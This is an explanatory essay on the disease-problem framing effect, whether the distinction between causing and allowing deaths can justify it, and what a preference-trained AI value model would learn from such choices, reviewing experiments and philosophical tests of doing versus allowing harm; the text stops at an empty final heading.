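# Causing versus allowing deaths as a moral defence of framing effects, in people and in AI value models

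## The disease problem and its proposed moral defence

A framing effect is a systematic change in choice or judgment between two descriptions that supposedly report the same facts. In the most famous example, people choose between two programmes against an epidemic. They tend to prefer the safe programme when they read how many lives it will save, and the risky one when they read how many people will die, although the numbers describe the same outcomes. Psychologists and economists usually call this a mistake. One defence of the choosers is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and that people are responding to this difference because the word "die" makes a programme sound like a cause of death. The dispute now matters in practice because developers train AI systems on human choices, and such a system can learn the pattern whether or not it has any moral merit.

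### The experiment and its replications

Tversky and Kahneman reported the experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They gave brief questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. In the story, the United States is preparing for an unusual disease that experts expect to kill 600 people, and officials must choose between two programmes whose consequences scientists have estimated exactly. One group of 152 students chose between programmes A and B. A separate group of 155 read the same story and chose between C and D.

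| Programme | What the students read | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will | 78% |

With 600 people in total, A and C look like the same programme, and so do B and D. Every option leaves 200 people alive on average. Yet support for the sure option was 50 percentage points lower among the students who read about deaths. This pair of questions is called the disease problem or, in most of the literature, the "Asian disease problem", after a word in the original story.

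Each student saw only one version, so no individual in this experiment gave inconsistent answers. But *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that the reversal persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People are typically puzzled when shown the conflict. After rereading, they still want the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, but they also want to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky thought the effect was more like a visual illusion than an arithmetic error.

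The effect replicates at a smaller size. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples, dropping the word "Asian" and naming the participants' own country. The original effect had a Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, of 1.13; theirs was 0.60, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.67. Where choices split near the middle, a d of 0.60 means a gap of somewhat under 30 percentage points between the two versions. The effect was significant in 86% of the samples, never significantly reversed, and varied between samples no more than chance would produce. Classroom effects can be larger. In *Exactly* (2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson describe a colleague's yearly class exercise in which 63% took the sure option in the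 "saved" version and 25% in the "die" version.

One notable replication failed. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, put a Covid version of the problem to 1,000 respondents in an American election survey in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points between the two wordings, which chance could explain. But Gaines had changed more than the disease. Respondents imagined running their state's pandemic policy and read that ending all restrictions "would cause 600 deaths per week", so in both versions the deaths followed from a decision to relax the rules. A study designed to vary the wording while holding the causing of deaths fixed might do something similar, but Gaines was not testing that, and the new text also made it easier to see that the two options were equal. Gaines compared the result with eleven other estimates from 2020. Most were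 at least as large as the estimate from the 36 samples, and none was as large as the original.

### How prospect theory explains the switch

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, their model of how people actually choose under risk, rather than how they should. In this model, people value outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, not as end states such as 200 survivors. Tversky and Kahneman take the "saved" wording to set the reference point at all 600 people dead, so that each survivor counts as a gain, and the "die" wording to set it at nobody dead, so that each death counts as a loss.

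The other ingredient is diminishing sensitivity: the first hundred lives make more of an impression than the sixth hundred, and the same goes for deaths. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) fitted a formula for the value v of a change of size x:

- for a gain, v = x^0.88
- for a loss, v = −2.25 · x^0.88

Both numbers are medians from 25 graduate students choosing between money gambles, so applying them to lives is only an illustration. It's easiest to start without the 2.25 or the theory's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities.

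In the "saved" version, saving 200 lives for sure scores 200^0.88, or about 106. The gamble scores one third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so the sure option is better. In the "die" version, 400 deaths for sure count as a loss of 400^0.88, or about 195. The gamble counts as a loss of two thirds of 600^0.88, or about 186, so the gamble is better. The same curve makes people cautious when they count lives saved from a baseline of 600 deaths, and risk-seeking when they count deaths from a baseline of none.

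The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's samples, most undergraduates refused to stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30. The disease result comes from the curve and the shifted reference point, and doesn't depend on loss aversion. Both options in the "die" version consist entirely of losses, so the factor makes both count for more (about 439 and 418) without changing which is worse.

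### Why theorists call the switch a mistake

Nothing so far shows that the students chose badly, since preferring certainty or preferring gambles is a matter of taste. The charge of irrationality depends on a further principle, which Tversky and Kahneman call invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). It says that different descriptions of the same choice problem should lead to the same choice, so a change of wording that doesn't affect the outcomes shouldn't affect the choice. They consider invariance so basic that theorists usually assume it without listing it among their axioms.

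With money, the price of breaking this rule is easy to see. Tversky and Kahneman describe 150 students who faced two decisions at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most of them (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, so it is $10 better either way. When a different group was shown the combined odds and amounts, all of them chose the better pair. So the habits behind the disease result, caution about gains and risk-taking about losses, can leave a person worse off.

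In the disease problem, invariance requires choosing either A and C or B and D, but it doesn't determine which pair to choose. Tversky and Kahneman conceded in 1981 that here it is "not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

The moral defence depends on a condition in the principle of invariance, which applies only to descriptions that the decision-maker would, on reflection, regard as the same problem. Someone who concludes on reflection that C means causing 400 deaths, while A means only allowing them, has not violated invariance, because they regard the two questions as different problems. Tversky and Kahneman came close to this idea when they remarked that the framing of an act can reflect whether someone accepts or rejects responsibility for its consequences.

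### Doing harm, allowing harm and omission bias

Doing harm means bringing it about oneself, while allowing harm means not preventing harm that has another source. Colombo (2024), in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, gives the standard example of one person who pushes a man into a pond, where he drowns, and another who is out jogging, sees a man drowning and runs on. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, defines the doctrine of doing and allowing as the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing equal harm, other things being equal. Doing harm can still sometimes be justified, and allowing it can sometimes be unjustified. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Fiona Woollard and two co-authors write that without some such difference, nobody could object to bombing civilians wherever this would minimise the total number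 of deaths in a war, and our failure to prevent children's deaths from malnutrition and measles ought to provoke an outcry. Many people who reject the bombing accept an agent-relative constraint, a rule against doing something oneself, even to prevent others from doing more of it.

Psychologists call some of this behaviour omission bias, meaning a tendency to judge harmful acts as worse than equally harmful omissions, or to prefer not acting. The term implies that the tendency is a mistake. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine that kills one child in a million, although the disease kills ten unvaccinated children in a million. A defender of the doctrine might say that the parent is declining to cause a death. A critic would reply that the parent has accepted ten times the risk to avoid being the cause. Calling the refusal a bias assumes that the critic is right, so it can't settle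 the argument. The term also fails to distinguish a moral judgment about acts from a plain reluctance to act.

That reluctance favours the default, which is what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. In the disease problem the default is 600 expected deaths, and both programmes require action, so neither choice amounts to doing nothing. The default is easy to confuse with the reference point, from which people count gains and losses. Both are 600 deaths in the "saved" version, but in the "die" version the reference point is no deaths, which is not what would happen if the decision-maker did nothing.

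### The defence

"200 people will be saved" describes a rescue. The disease kills the other 400, and the chooser has only failed to save them. "If Program C is adopted, 400 people will die" mentions the deaths right after the decision, as though adopting C caused them. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, a conscientious chooser has a reason to avoid C that does not count against A, and D at least offers some chance of harming nobody. Choosing A in the first framing and D in the second would then reflect a moral difference and would not be irrational. *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo, 2018) proposes a version of this account to explain what people are thinking, not to justify their choices. The philosopher Tamara Horowitz used the resemblance between framing effects and the distinction between doing and allowing harm to argue against the moral doctrine, claiming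 that the intuition behind it is itself a product of counting gains and losses.

Some evidence from the trolley problem fits the psychological half of this story. In that problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will run over one. Colombo describes an experiment in which the psychologists Petrinovich and O'Neill described the bystander's options to one group in terms of killing and to another in terms of saving. People agreed more strongly with almost any statement when it was worded as saving. The choice of verb therefore affected their moral judgments, but this is weaker support than it seems, because "kill" explicitly describes something an agent does, unlike the disease problem's "will die".

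A psychological explanation of the choices is not enough to justify them, because a sentence can sound like an accusation without any change in the facts it describes. For the defence to justify the choices, adopting C would have to cause deaths that adopting A merely allows, but A and C appear to be the same programme.

### What an AI would learn from such choices

A value model is the part of an AI system that represents what is good, bad, permitted or forbidden. Developers often build one by showing people pairs of options, recording which option each person prefers, and training a model to predict those preferences. The data could include the disease problem or, more realistically, thousands of medical and emergency-planning decisions with the same structure.

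A model that is sensitive to the wording will learn to favour the sure programme under one description and reject it under the other. Whoever writes the descriptions can then steer the system's advice without changing any facts. If the wording is hidden from the model, it would learn something close to indifference, which fits neither group, because the sure option got about 47% of the choices across both 1981 groups combined.

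Training the asymmetry away, so that the model counts all deaths alike, also has a drawback. If some of these choices express a real conviction that causing deaths is worse than allowing them, the training removes a rule that many people live by. That rule is also useful in an AI system, because it would help stop the system from killing a few people to save a larger number.

Someone who has to decide what to do with the asymmetry can reach one of three verdicts:

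- Keep it. The model treats a death it would cause as harder to justify than a death it would allow. The difference has to follow the facts about causation, since a model that merely reacts to the word "die" has learned something else.
- Correct it. The model must give the same answer to both descriptions, and a developer still has to choose which answer.
- Leave it open. The model represents both views, and where they recommend different actions it reports the conflict or hands the decision to a person.

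The verdict on whether a framing effect is morally defensible may differ from case to case, and the order of the questions matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", the two groups were answering different questions and no moral theory is needed to explain the gap. If both groups understood the same facts, the next questions are whether the deaths are caused or allowed, and whether that matters morally. Then there are the rival explanations, that loss aversion produces the moral intuition or that people simply dislike acting. Risk raises a further puzzle, even for someone convinced that causing deaths is worse than allowing them, because programme D carries a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths and it is not clear why someone anxious to avoid causing deaths should prefer it. A developer needs these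 answers before deciding how to represent the verdict in a value model and what to test for afterwards.

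## Checking whether the two descriptions report the same choice

The numbers in the two versions match, but the students read only a sentence about each programme and had to imagine the rest. If "saved" made them picture one kind of programme and "die" another, choosing A and D was not inconsistent.

Psychologists already allow for this in other kinds of framing. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) distinguishes equivalency framing, in which two descriptions are supposed to report the same facts, from emphasis framing, in which each description highlights a different aspect. For example, government aid to the poor is both a humanitarian act and an expense. Someone who supports it after hearing about the poor and opposes it after hearing about the budget is not being inconsistent.

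Researchers usually treat the disease problem as equivalency framing, in which two descriptions report the same choice. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to value a thing differently under two descriptions while knowing they are equivalent. In his example, Agamemnon kills his daughter Iphigenia, which is both obeying a goddess and murdering his child, and each description gives him a different reason. Kühberger finds this harder to accept for a pair like "70% success" and "30% failure". The disease problem looks much more like the percentages, unless readers infer something from the word "die" about how the deaths come about.

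### Different programmes behind the same numbers

The original story describes the programmes only as ways to "combat the disease", which could mean a vaccine, a treatment, a cure, a quarantine or mosquito nets. Dreisbach (2012), in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, argues that people may assume different measures depending on which version they read.

In the "saved" version, it is natural to imagine healthy people whom a vaccine would protect. Programme A might be a known vaccine with only enough doses for 200 people, and B an experimental vaccine that is plentiful but may not work. Choosing B then exposes 200 people to a two-in-three risk of death when they would certainly have been safe under A. Dreisbach calls this harmful positive agency, meaning harm that results from what someone does. Under A, the other 400 die because there is no vaccine for them, and the chooser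 only allows their deaths. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing therefore has a reason to choose A.

Dreisbach suggests that people reading the "die" version imagine that all 600 are already infected. C might be a known treatment that works for only some patients, and D an experimental one that will work for everyone or for nobody. D gives every patient the same chance, which seems fair. If D fails, the chooser foresaw that patients might die but didn't intend it, and many philosophers think a harm is easier to justify when it is foreseen but not intended. Dreisbach claims only that this reasoning would seem plausible to people, not that they go through it consciously or that it would survive every objection.

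This shows that someone could choose A and D without contradiction, but not that the students did. Dreisbach has no data on what they imagined, and both groups read that the country was "preparing for" an outbreak, which hardly suggests that 600 people were already ill. The argument also uses a different principle for each version, although both principles apply to both versions. If B is wrong because it gambles with 200 people whom the known vaccine would have protected, D is wrong for the same reason, since the known treatment would have cured 200 patients. And if D is fair because everyone gets the same chance, so is B. Dreisbach answers that infected people have already suffered a harm, so the chooser is only distributing chances of survival. That might make D seem less objectionable than B, but the known treatment would still have saved 200 people for certain.

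### The same programme seen as doing or allowing harm

Colombo's 2018 hypothesis doesn't require people to imagine different programmes, and Colombo's version of the problem specifies that they are all vaccination programmes. The hypothesis is that the shift in reference point described by prospect theory makes A look like allowing deaths and C look like causing them. People then feel little pressure to gamble in the "saved" version, because they would only be allowing the remaining deaths.

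Colombo overstates this contrast by saying that plan C is described as "killing" 400 people. Tversky and Kahneman's students read only that 400 people "will die", so the hypothesis requires "will die" to suggest harmful action by itself. The 1981 results can't show that it does, and Colombo claims only that the hypothesis fits them at least as well as prospect theory.

Which of these accounts is right matters for judging whether the choices were consistent. On Dreisbach's account, the two groups had different beliefs about what the programmes would do, whereas on Colombo's they may have believed the same things and reacted to a verbal cue. Colombo suggests that when a case has no obvious answer, people look for similarities to clearer cases and take hints from the wording. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't justify the choices.

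The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks that, on reflection, both programmes merely allow deaths. Colombo objects that Kamm starts from a definition of harming, when philosophers are supposed to build the definition from intuitions about cases. Even if that objection to her method is fair, it gives no reason to believe that C causes deaths and A doesn't.

### Adding the cause of death

Dreisbach later developed the argument about different means in an article with Daniel Guevara, who had supervised the dissertation. In *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2017) takes their basic idea to be that the 400 might die from the programme itself. The "die" version would then offer a choice between certain and possible harm, and the "saved" version a choice between certain and possible benefit. Chappell responds by changing the wording to "400 will die of the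 disease". This seems to rule out deaths from a vaccine, and Chappell expects that people would still prefer the gamble. If so, a special aversion to causing deaths can't explain why their preference changes between the two versions.

A commenter on the post replied that the new words don't solve the problem, because people naturally take "if A is done, B will happen" to mean that doing A causes B. "If the programme is adopted, 400 people will die of the disease" can therefore still mean that the programme causes their deaths from the disease, for example by diverting medicine from them. Chappell accepted this and suggested writing that there "will still" be 400 people who die of the disease. The commenter thought that would probably work, provided the extra word removed the suggestion of causation and kept the two versions matched.

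That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because "still" implies that these people were going to die anyway, which moves the reference point to 600 deaths. Prospect theory then predicts a preference for the sure option. So if adding "still" made the switch disappear, prospect theory could explain the result as easily as the moral account could. It would be more informative if the switch persisted, because the moral account could then do little to explain it.

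Chappell and the commenter relied on their own sense of how the sentences sound. No published experiment appears to have added "of the disease" or "still" and changed nothing else.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

The same commenter had noticed that students discussing trolley problems often assume an outcome isn't guaranteed unless someone says it is, so they might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". The psychologist David Mandel devoted a 2014 paper to this possibility.

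Reading the numbers as "at least" would make the switch sensible. If at least 200 people survive under A, between 200 and 600 survive. If at least 400 die under C, between 0 and 200 survive. A reader who considered every number in each range equally likely would expect 400 survivors from A and 100 from C. The gamble, if its numbers are exact, saves 200 on average under either wording, so choosing A and D would save the most lives in expectation.

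Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". One of his experiments used the original story, with about 38 people in each condition, and Simmons and Nelson give the results:

- With the original wording, 58% took the sure option in the "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version.
- With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%.

The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with such small groups that could easily be chance (p = 0.293). Mandel put more weight on a separate question about how strongly people preferred their choice. Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly". They didn't reproduce Mandel's result on strength of preference either. Their colleague's class exercise had always used "exactly" too.

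Mandel also asked people how they had understood the numbers. *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* (Claus and Walch, 2024) reports that 64% said they had read them as "at least", and that only these people showed the usual framing effect. This support may be weaker than it looks, because Mandel asked about the numbers straight after the choice, and people may have been justifying what they had just done. When Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about the numbers in a 2022 experiment, 79% reported an exact reading, and both they and the rest showed the framing effect.

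Claus and Walch then gave both versions to 52 students in Germany, with the German word for "exactly" before the numbers in the sure option and the probabilities in the gamble. The sure option got 51.9% of choices in the "saved" version and 34.6% in the "die" version.

Another of their experiments, with 101 students, suggests a different explanation. Some students read "up to 200 people will be saved" or "up to 400 people will die", and others read the same sentences with "at most", which also sets a maximum. If people were responding to the range of possible numbers, both phrases should have made the sure option more popular in the "die" version, where a maximum is good news. Only "at most" had this effect, with 42% choosing the sure option in the "saved" version and 56% in the "die" version. "Up to" produced the usual pattern (59% against 45%). Claus and Walch think that "at most 200 will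 be saved" draws attention to the people who won't be, and that people respond to whichever part of the outcome they notice.

Chick, Reyna and Corbin also challenged Mandel, in *Framing effects are robust to linguistic disambiguation* (2016). They too found a significant effect with "exactly", and they tried training participants to fill in what an option left unsaid. They favour fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people mostly compare the rough meaning of the options. Saving some people sounds better than possibly saving none, and some people dying sounds worse than possibly none dying. If so, the framing effect should depend heavily on the words about "nobody" in the gamble. Experiments by this group and others typically find that the effect vanishes when the gamble mentions only the chance that 600 people will be saved, or will die, and grows when it mentions only the chance that nobody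 will. Leaving out part of the gamble's description doesn't change who or what causes the deaths, so these results are also hard to explain on the moral account.

"At least" readings probably explain some people's choices. They can't be the whole explanation, since several experiments have found the effect with exact numbers.

### Giving people both halves of the outcome

"Exactly 200 people will be saved" still leaves out the other 400. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested what happens when the description of the sure option is complete. In the study, 1,697 American adults each chose between a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The description of the gamble always included both possible outcomes. The table gives the share of choices that went to the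 gamble and illustrates the descriptions with numbers from the original disease problem.

| What the sure option mentions | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good half ("200 saved" / "200 do not die") | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| Both halves | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Only the bad half ("400 not saved" / "400 die") | 35.2% | 47.5% |

The two versions of the standard disease problem correspond to the top left and bottom right figures, which differ by almost 24 points. Those versions differ in both the verb and the half of the outcome that people read about. When people read both halves, the gap between the two wordings was 10 points. Earlier studies had usually found no gap with complete descriptions, but they typically had fewer than 100 participants for this comparison, while DeKay had 477.

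The bottom row comes closest to testing Colombo's hypothesis. "400 people are not saved" describes a failure to help, while "400 people die" leaves the cause open. People gambled 12 points more often after reading "die", as one would expect if "die" sounds like doing harm. But each figure in that row comes from only about 60 people, and only one of the four scenarios was about human lives. The wording also affected choices in each scenario separately, including the investment, and reluctance to cause deaths can't explain why people take more risks with money.

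DeKay's best explanation is that some phrases sound worse than others. In the model that accounts for the remaining gap, "400 people will die" scores −1 and "400 people will not be saved" scores −0.23, on a scale from −1 to +1.

### Explaining why saving some means losing others

A much older experiment comes closest to stating the cause of death. In *An information processing view of framing effects*, Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) suspected that people don't see why saving 200 should mean losing 400, because the original story gives no reason, so they wrote a version that does. In it, 600 patients have a fatal disease, and there is only enough of a rare substance to cure 200. The doctors can give full doses to 200 patients or divide the supply among all 600, which has a one-in-three chance of curing everyone and otherwise cures nobody. In the "die" version, the sure option is that 400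 patients "will not receive the substance, so that 400 people will die".

Jou and colleagues gave 320 students eight such scenarios, four about lives and four about property. Without the explanation, students chose the sure option 64% of the time under the positive wording and 36% under the negative wording. With it, they did so 48% and 46% of the time. In a second experiment, 160 other students each answered a single problem. The gap between the wordings was 48 points (70% against 22%) without the explanation and 8 points (48% against 40%) with it. The 8-point gap could be chance in a sample of that size.

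In the second experiment, Jou and colleagues also gave people an unrelated task and then asked for the number that the problem had left out. Someone who had read how many would be saved, for example, had to say how many would be lost. Only 41% of people got it right without the explanation, compared with 89% with it, although almost everyone remembered the numbers they had read. This is the best evidence that the two versions, though formally equivalent, lead readers to understand the choice differently. In an earlier pilot study, a plain reminder of the equivalence had only a weak effect on the disease problem, so stating it doesn't seem to be enough.

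Dreisbach could welcome this result, because the two groups chose alike once they knew how the programmes worked and that this was the same in both versions. Colombo could also point out that people who don't receive a scarce medicine are clearly people the chooser has failed to save. But the new text supplied the means, the missing half of the outcome and the cause of death at once, so we can't tell which of them removed the difference between the groups. The difference disappeared across lives and property combined, which again suggests something more general than a concern about killing.

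Two smaller findings count against the moral account. In another pilot study, Jou and colleagues told people to imagine that they were the captain of a sinking ship, and so personally responsible, but this did not change their answers. Jou and colleagues also list a reluctance to be "sending 400 of them to death" among the reasons for rejecting the sure option under the "saved" wording, so a person who thinks of the 400 can evidently see the sure option as doing harm too.

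Removing the ambiguity doesn't show which option is right. When given the explanation, the students in the first experiment mostly chose to gamble with lives under either wording, often because they thought everyone should have an equal chance. DeKay's participants mostly took the sure option when they read both halves, although most of their choices weren't about human lives.

### A rewriting test

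A developer who finds a switch like this in people's choices, or in a model's, can check for missing information by rewriting the problem. The new text should give the exact number of people who live and who die in every outcome, and the cause of death. It should also explain how the programmes work, or readers will supply their own explanation.

For the disease problem, both groups could read that exactly 600 people have a disease that will kill them all without treatment, and that there are exactly 200 full doses of medicine. The options would then be:

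| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | Exactly 200 people get a full dose and are saved. Exactly 400 get none and are not saved from the disease. | Exactly 200 people get a full dose and do not die. Exactly 400 get none and die of the disease. |
| Gamble | All 600 share the medicine. There is a 1/3 probability that exactly 600 are saved, and a 2/3 probability that none are saved from the disease. | All 600 share the medicine. There is a 1/3 probability that none die, and a 2/3 probability that exactly 600 die of the disease. |

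Each person should see one version, chosen at random, and some groups should see the original wording so that the experimenter can compare the gaps. Adding the exact numbers, the missing halves and the cause in separate steps would show which of them affects the gap. If each person makes one choice, the experiment needs about 330 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one DeKay found with complete descriptions. After some unrelated questions, the experimenter should also ask participants how many people die under the sure option and what kills them.

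A further pair of texts can test the moral distinction directly. Suppose the sure option gives all 600 people a drug that cures the disease but kills exactly 400 of them through its side effects. The same number of people survive as in the original option, but now the programme causes the deaths. People who care about the difference between causing and allowing deaths should like this option less than the original, whether it is described in terms of people saved or people dying. If their choices change with the verb but not with the cause of the deaths, they are responding to the wording.

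If people stop switching their choice once both descriptions are complete, they were originally answering an incomplete question. A developer should then collect new choices using the full descriptions, because the old ones are poor evidence of any moral conviction, whether the developer wants to preserve it or train it away. If people who can correctly say how many die and why still switch, missing information doesn't explain the switch.

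## Deciding whether a death is caused or allowed, and whether it matters

Someone who understands both versions of the disease problem and still switches programmes between them may argue that programme C would cause 400 deaths, while programme A would only fail to prevent them. Checking this claim requires a test that gives the same answer whichever verb the description uses, so it has to be based on how the deaths come about. Philosophers have developed several such tests, mostly by comparing pairs of cases in which the same numbers of people live and die.

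### The two Rescue cases

In *Killing and Letting Die*, the philosopher Philippa Foot describes a jeep on its way to save five people from the incoming tide, with no time to spare. In Rescue I, the people in the jeep hear of someone who needs saving from a different disaster, and they leave him to die. In Rescue II, a man is stuck on the narrow road ahead. He will be all right if the jeep stops, but it can reach the five only by driving over him.

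It seems clear to Foot that the rescuers may leave the man in Rescue I but must not drive over the man in Rescue II. Yet one person dies and five live in both cases, so the two are equivalent under a rule that only counts survivors.

Foot argues that a death results from a particular sequence of events, which a coroner identifies when deciding what someone died of. A person who starts the fatal sequence, or keeps it going, is the agent of the death. A person who lets a sequence run that began without them only allows the death. The distinction doesn't depend on intention. She thinks it would be wrong to make a life-saving substance by a process whose fumes kill a bystander, even if the death is only a side effect.

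She is not contrasting acts with omissions either. Turning off a respirator is an act, but it seems to her morally the same as allowing a death, and a respirator that someone had to switch on every morning would raise the same moral problems as an ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of an omission that causes an outcome rather than merely allowing it, in which an actor spoils a performance by staying at home.

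### Actions, boulders and belongings

Warren Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) criticises Foot's account and returns to the distinction between action and inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn holds that a person's agency is positive if their most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and negative if it is a failure to prevent the harm. In Rescue I, driving towards the five contributes to the one man's death only because it means that nobody goes to him. The failure to go to him explains his death more directly, so the agency is negative. In Rescue II, the most direct contribution is driving over the man, so the agency is positive.

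Quinn also counts the actions of some objects as a person's own. Suppose you are on a train that is taking you to people you want to save, and you see a man tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to arrive. Quinn says that you kill him, because the train is acting as your agent. On his account, you would not have killed the man if you had let the train run for some other reason and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it. This makes the test hard for an observer to apply, since two passengers could both let the train run, and only one might count as killing the man because of their different reasons.

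In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) returns to Foot's sequences and asks what belongs in one. In all her main cases, Bob will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital, and a boulder kills Victor.

| What Bob does | Woollard's label |
|---|---|
| Pushes the boulder off the road, and it rolls down onto Victor | Doing harm |
| Declines to drive his car into the path of a boulder already rolling towards Victor | Allowing harm |
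| Drives his own car away from a spot where it would have stopped the boulder | Allowing harm |
| Drives Victor's car away from a spot where it would have stopped the boulder | Doing harm |

Some facts, such as a boulder rolling downhill, can be steps in a sequence leading to a death. Others, such as the absence of a wall, are normally background conditions. Bob does harm if a fact about his behaviour is one of the steps, and allows harm if his behaviour matters only as background. The absence of a barrier counts as a step if the barrier belonged to the victim. This is why the last two rows get different labels, although Bob drives a car away in both. "Belonging" here is broader than legal ownership, so a borrowed car counts.

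Kamm's test, which Woollard develops, is who would impose on whom. Suppose a driver swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian. The driver accepts damage to the car so as not to impose on the pedestrian. If the driver instead hits the tree to save the pedestrian from some other danger, the pedestrian's need imposes on the driver, even if the damage is the same. Kamm adds that someone we let die loses only the life he would have had with our help. The man in Rescue I needed the rescuers to survive, but the man on the road in Rescue II would have lived if the jeep had never come, so driving over him takes something he had without their help.

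### The poisoner and the bodyguard

Colombo's 2024 paper builds a more formal test from the work of Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher of causation. Alice poisons someone's drink. The victim's bodyguard has an antidote and doesn't give it. Three variables describe the case:

- A = 1 if Alice poisons the drink, and 0 if she doesn't
- B = 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and 0 if not
- D = 1 if the victim dies, and 0 if the victim lives

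The equation is D = A & not-B, meaning that the victim dies if there is poison and no antidote. Here A is 1 and B is 0, so D is 1. Changing either value would save the victim, so the death depends on the bodyguard as much as on Alice. Dependence alone therefore can't distinguish killing from letting die.

Hitchcock's solution is to give each variable a default value, the one it takes in the normal course of events. "Default" here is broader than "what happens if the decision-maker does nothing". Any other value is deviant and needs an explanation. Normally nobody poisons a drink, nobody hands out antidotes and the victim lives, so all three defaults are 0.

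To classify one person's conduct, we set that person's variable to its default, keep the other person's variable at its actual value, and work out D. If D returns to its default, the person's conduct explains the death by itself. Hitchcock calls that causal network self-contained, and Colombo counts the conduct as doing harm. If D stays deviant, explaining the death requires something from outside the network, and the person only allowed the harm.

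Setting A to 0 while B stays at 0 changes D to 0, so Alice does harm. B is already at its default of 0, so setting it to 0 while A stays at 1 leaves D at 1, and the bodyguard allows harm. These results come from the formal definition. Colombo's informal explanation, that the victim cannot survive if Alice poisons the drink, is wrong for this example because the antidote would work.

Whether a death counts as caused or allowed depends on the defaults, meaning what is considered normal. Only the defaults vary in the next table. In every case, Alice poisons the drink, the bodyguard does nothing and the victim dies.

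| What is normal | Alice | Bodyguard |
|---|---|---|
| No poison, no antidote (A = 0, B = 0) | Does harm | Allows harm |
| No poison, antidote given as a precaution (A = 0, B = 1) | Does harm | Does harm |
| Poison in every drink, antidote always given (A = 1, B = 1) | Allows harm | Does harm |

The middle row is believable, because leaving out the antidote looks more like an act if giving it is the bodyguard's daily job. Colombo mentions that many people similarly describe starving one's own baby as harming it, although this is clearly a case of allowing harm.

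The last row is much harder to accept, because Alice has still poisoned someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar counterexample to a simpler test, under which an agent allows a death if it would have happened in the agent's absence. A Gestapo officer tortures a prisoner to death, but a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home. The officer has plainly killed the prisoner, even if such killings are routine.

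Colombo could answer that poisoning is deviant even where it is common, because "normal" also covers what people ought to do. That gives the right label for Alice, but only by putting a moral judgment into the model, so the label can't then be used to support that judgment. People do seem to classify behaviour this way. According to the encyclopedia, Cushman and colleagues found that moral appraisals affect whether people describe something as doing or allowing. So the model may explain well why people disagree about the label, but they would have to agree on the defaults before they could decide who is right.

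### Withdrawing aid

The tests disagree most about taking away protection. Suppose a doctor has connected a patient to a respirator, then unplugs that patient to save five new arrivals who will die without it. On Quinn's view, this is doing harm, because the doctor's contribution is an action. Foot, however, treats removing a barrier to harm as a way of allowing it.

Both answers have odd implications in other cases. In an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy pulls it away. It would be odd to say that the enemy only allowed the death. In another, because of a misunderstanding, your accountant is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save the lives of people in a poor village. If you phoned to stop it, it would be just as odd to say that you killed the villagers.

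According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan holds that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided the barrier and it either needs more from the agent or hasn't started to work. The firefighter who moves the net to catch five other people therefore only allows the first person's death, and is permitted to do so. Woollard thinks the distinction depends on who the barrier belongs to. If the interest on your savings has fed the village for a year, the aid is already working and needs nothing more from you, but stopping it is still allowing harm because the money is yours. Taking the villagers' own money would be doing harm. Other philosophers put the removal of barriers in a third category, separate from doing and allowing harm, and the encyclopedia reports experiments suggesting that ordinary people do too.

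Many public health decisions are like this. Lifting Covid restrictions removes a barrier between people and a virus, so Gaines's statement that this "would cause" deaths presupposes Quinn's view, which is still disputed. A ministry that keeps doses in its warehouse is deciding whom to help, but if it recalls doses it has already given to patients, then on Woollard's view it is taking away something that belongs to them.

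### Applying the tests to the disease problem

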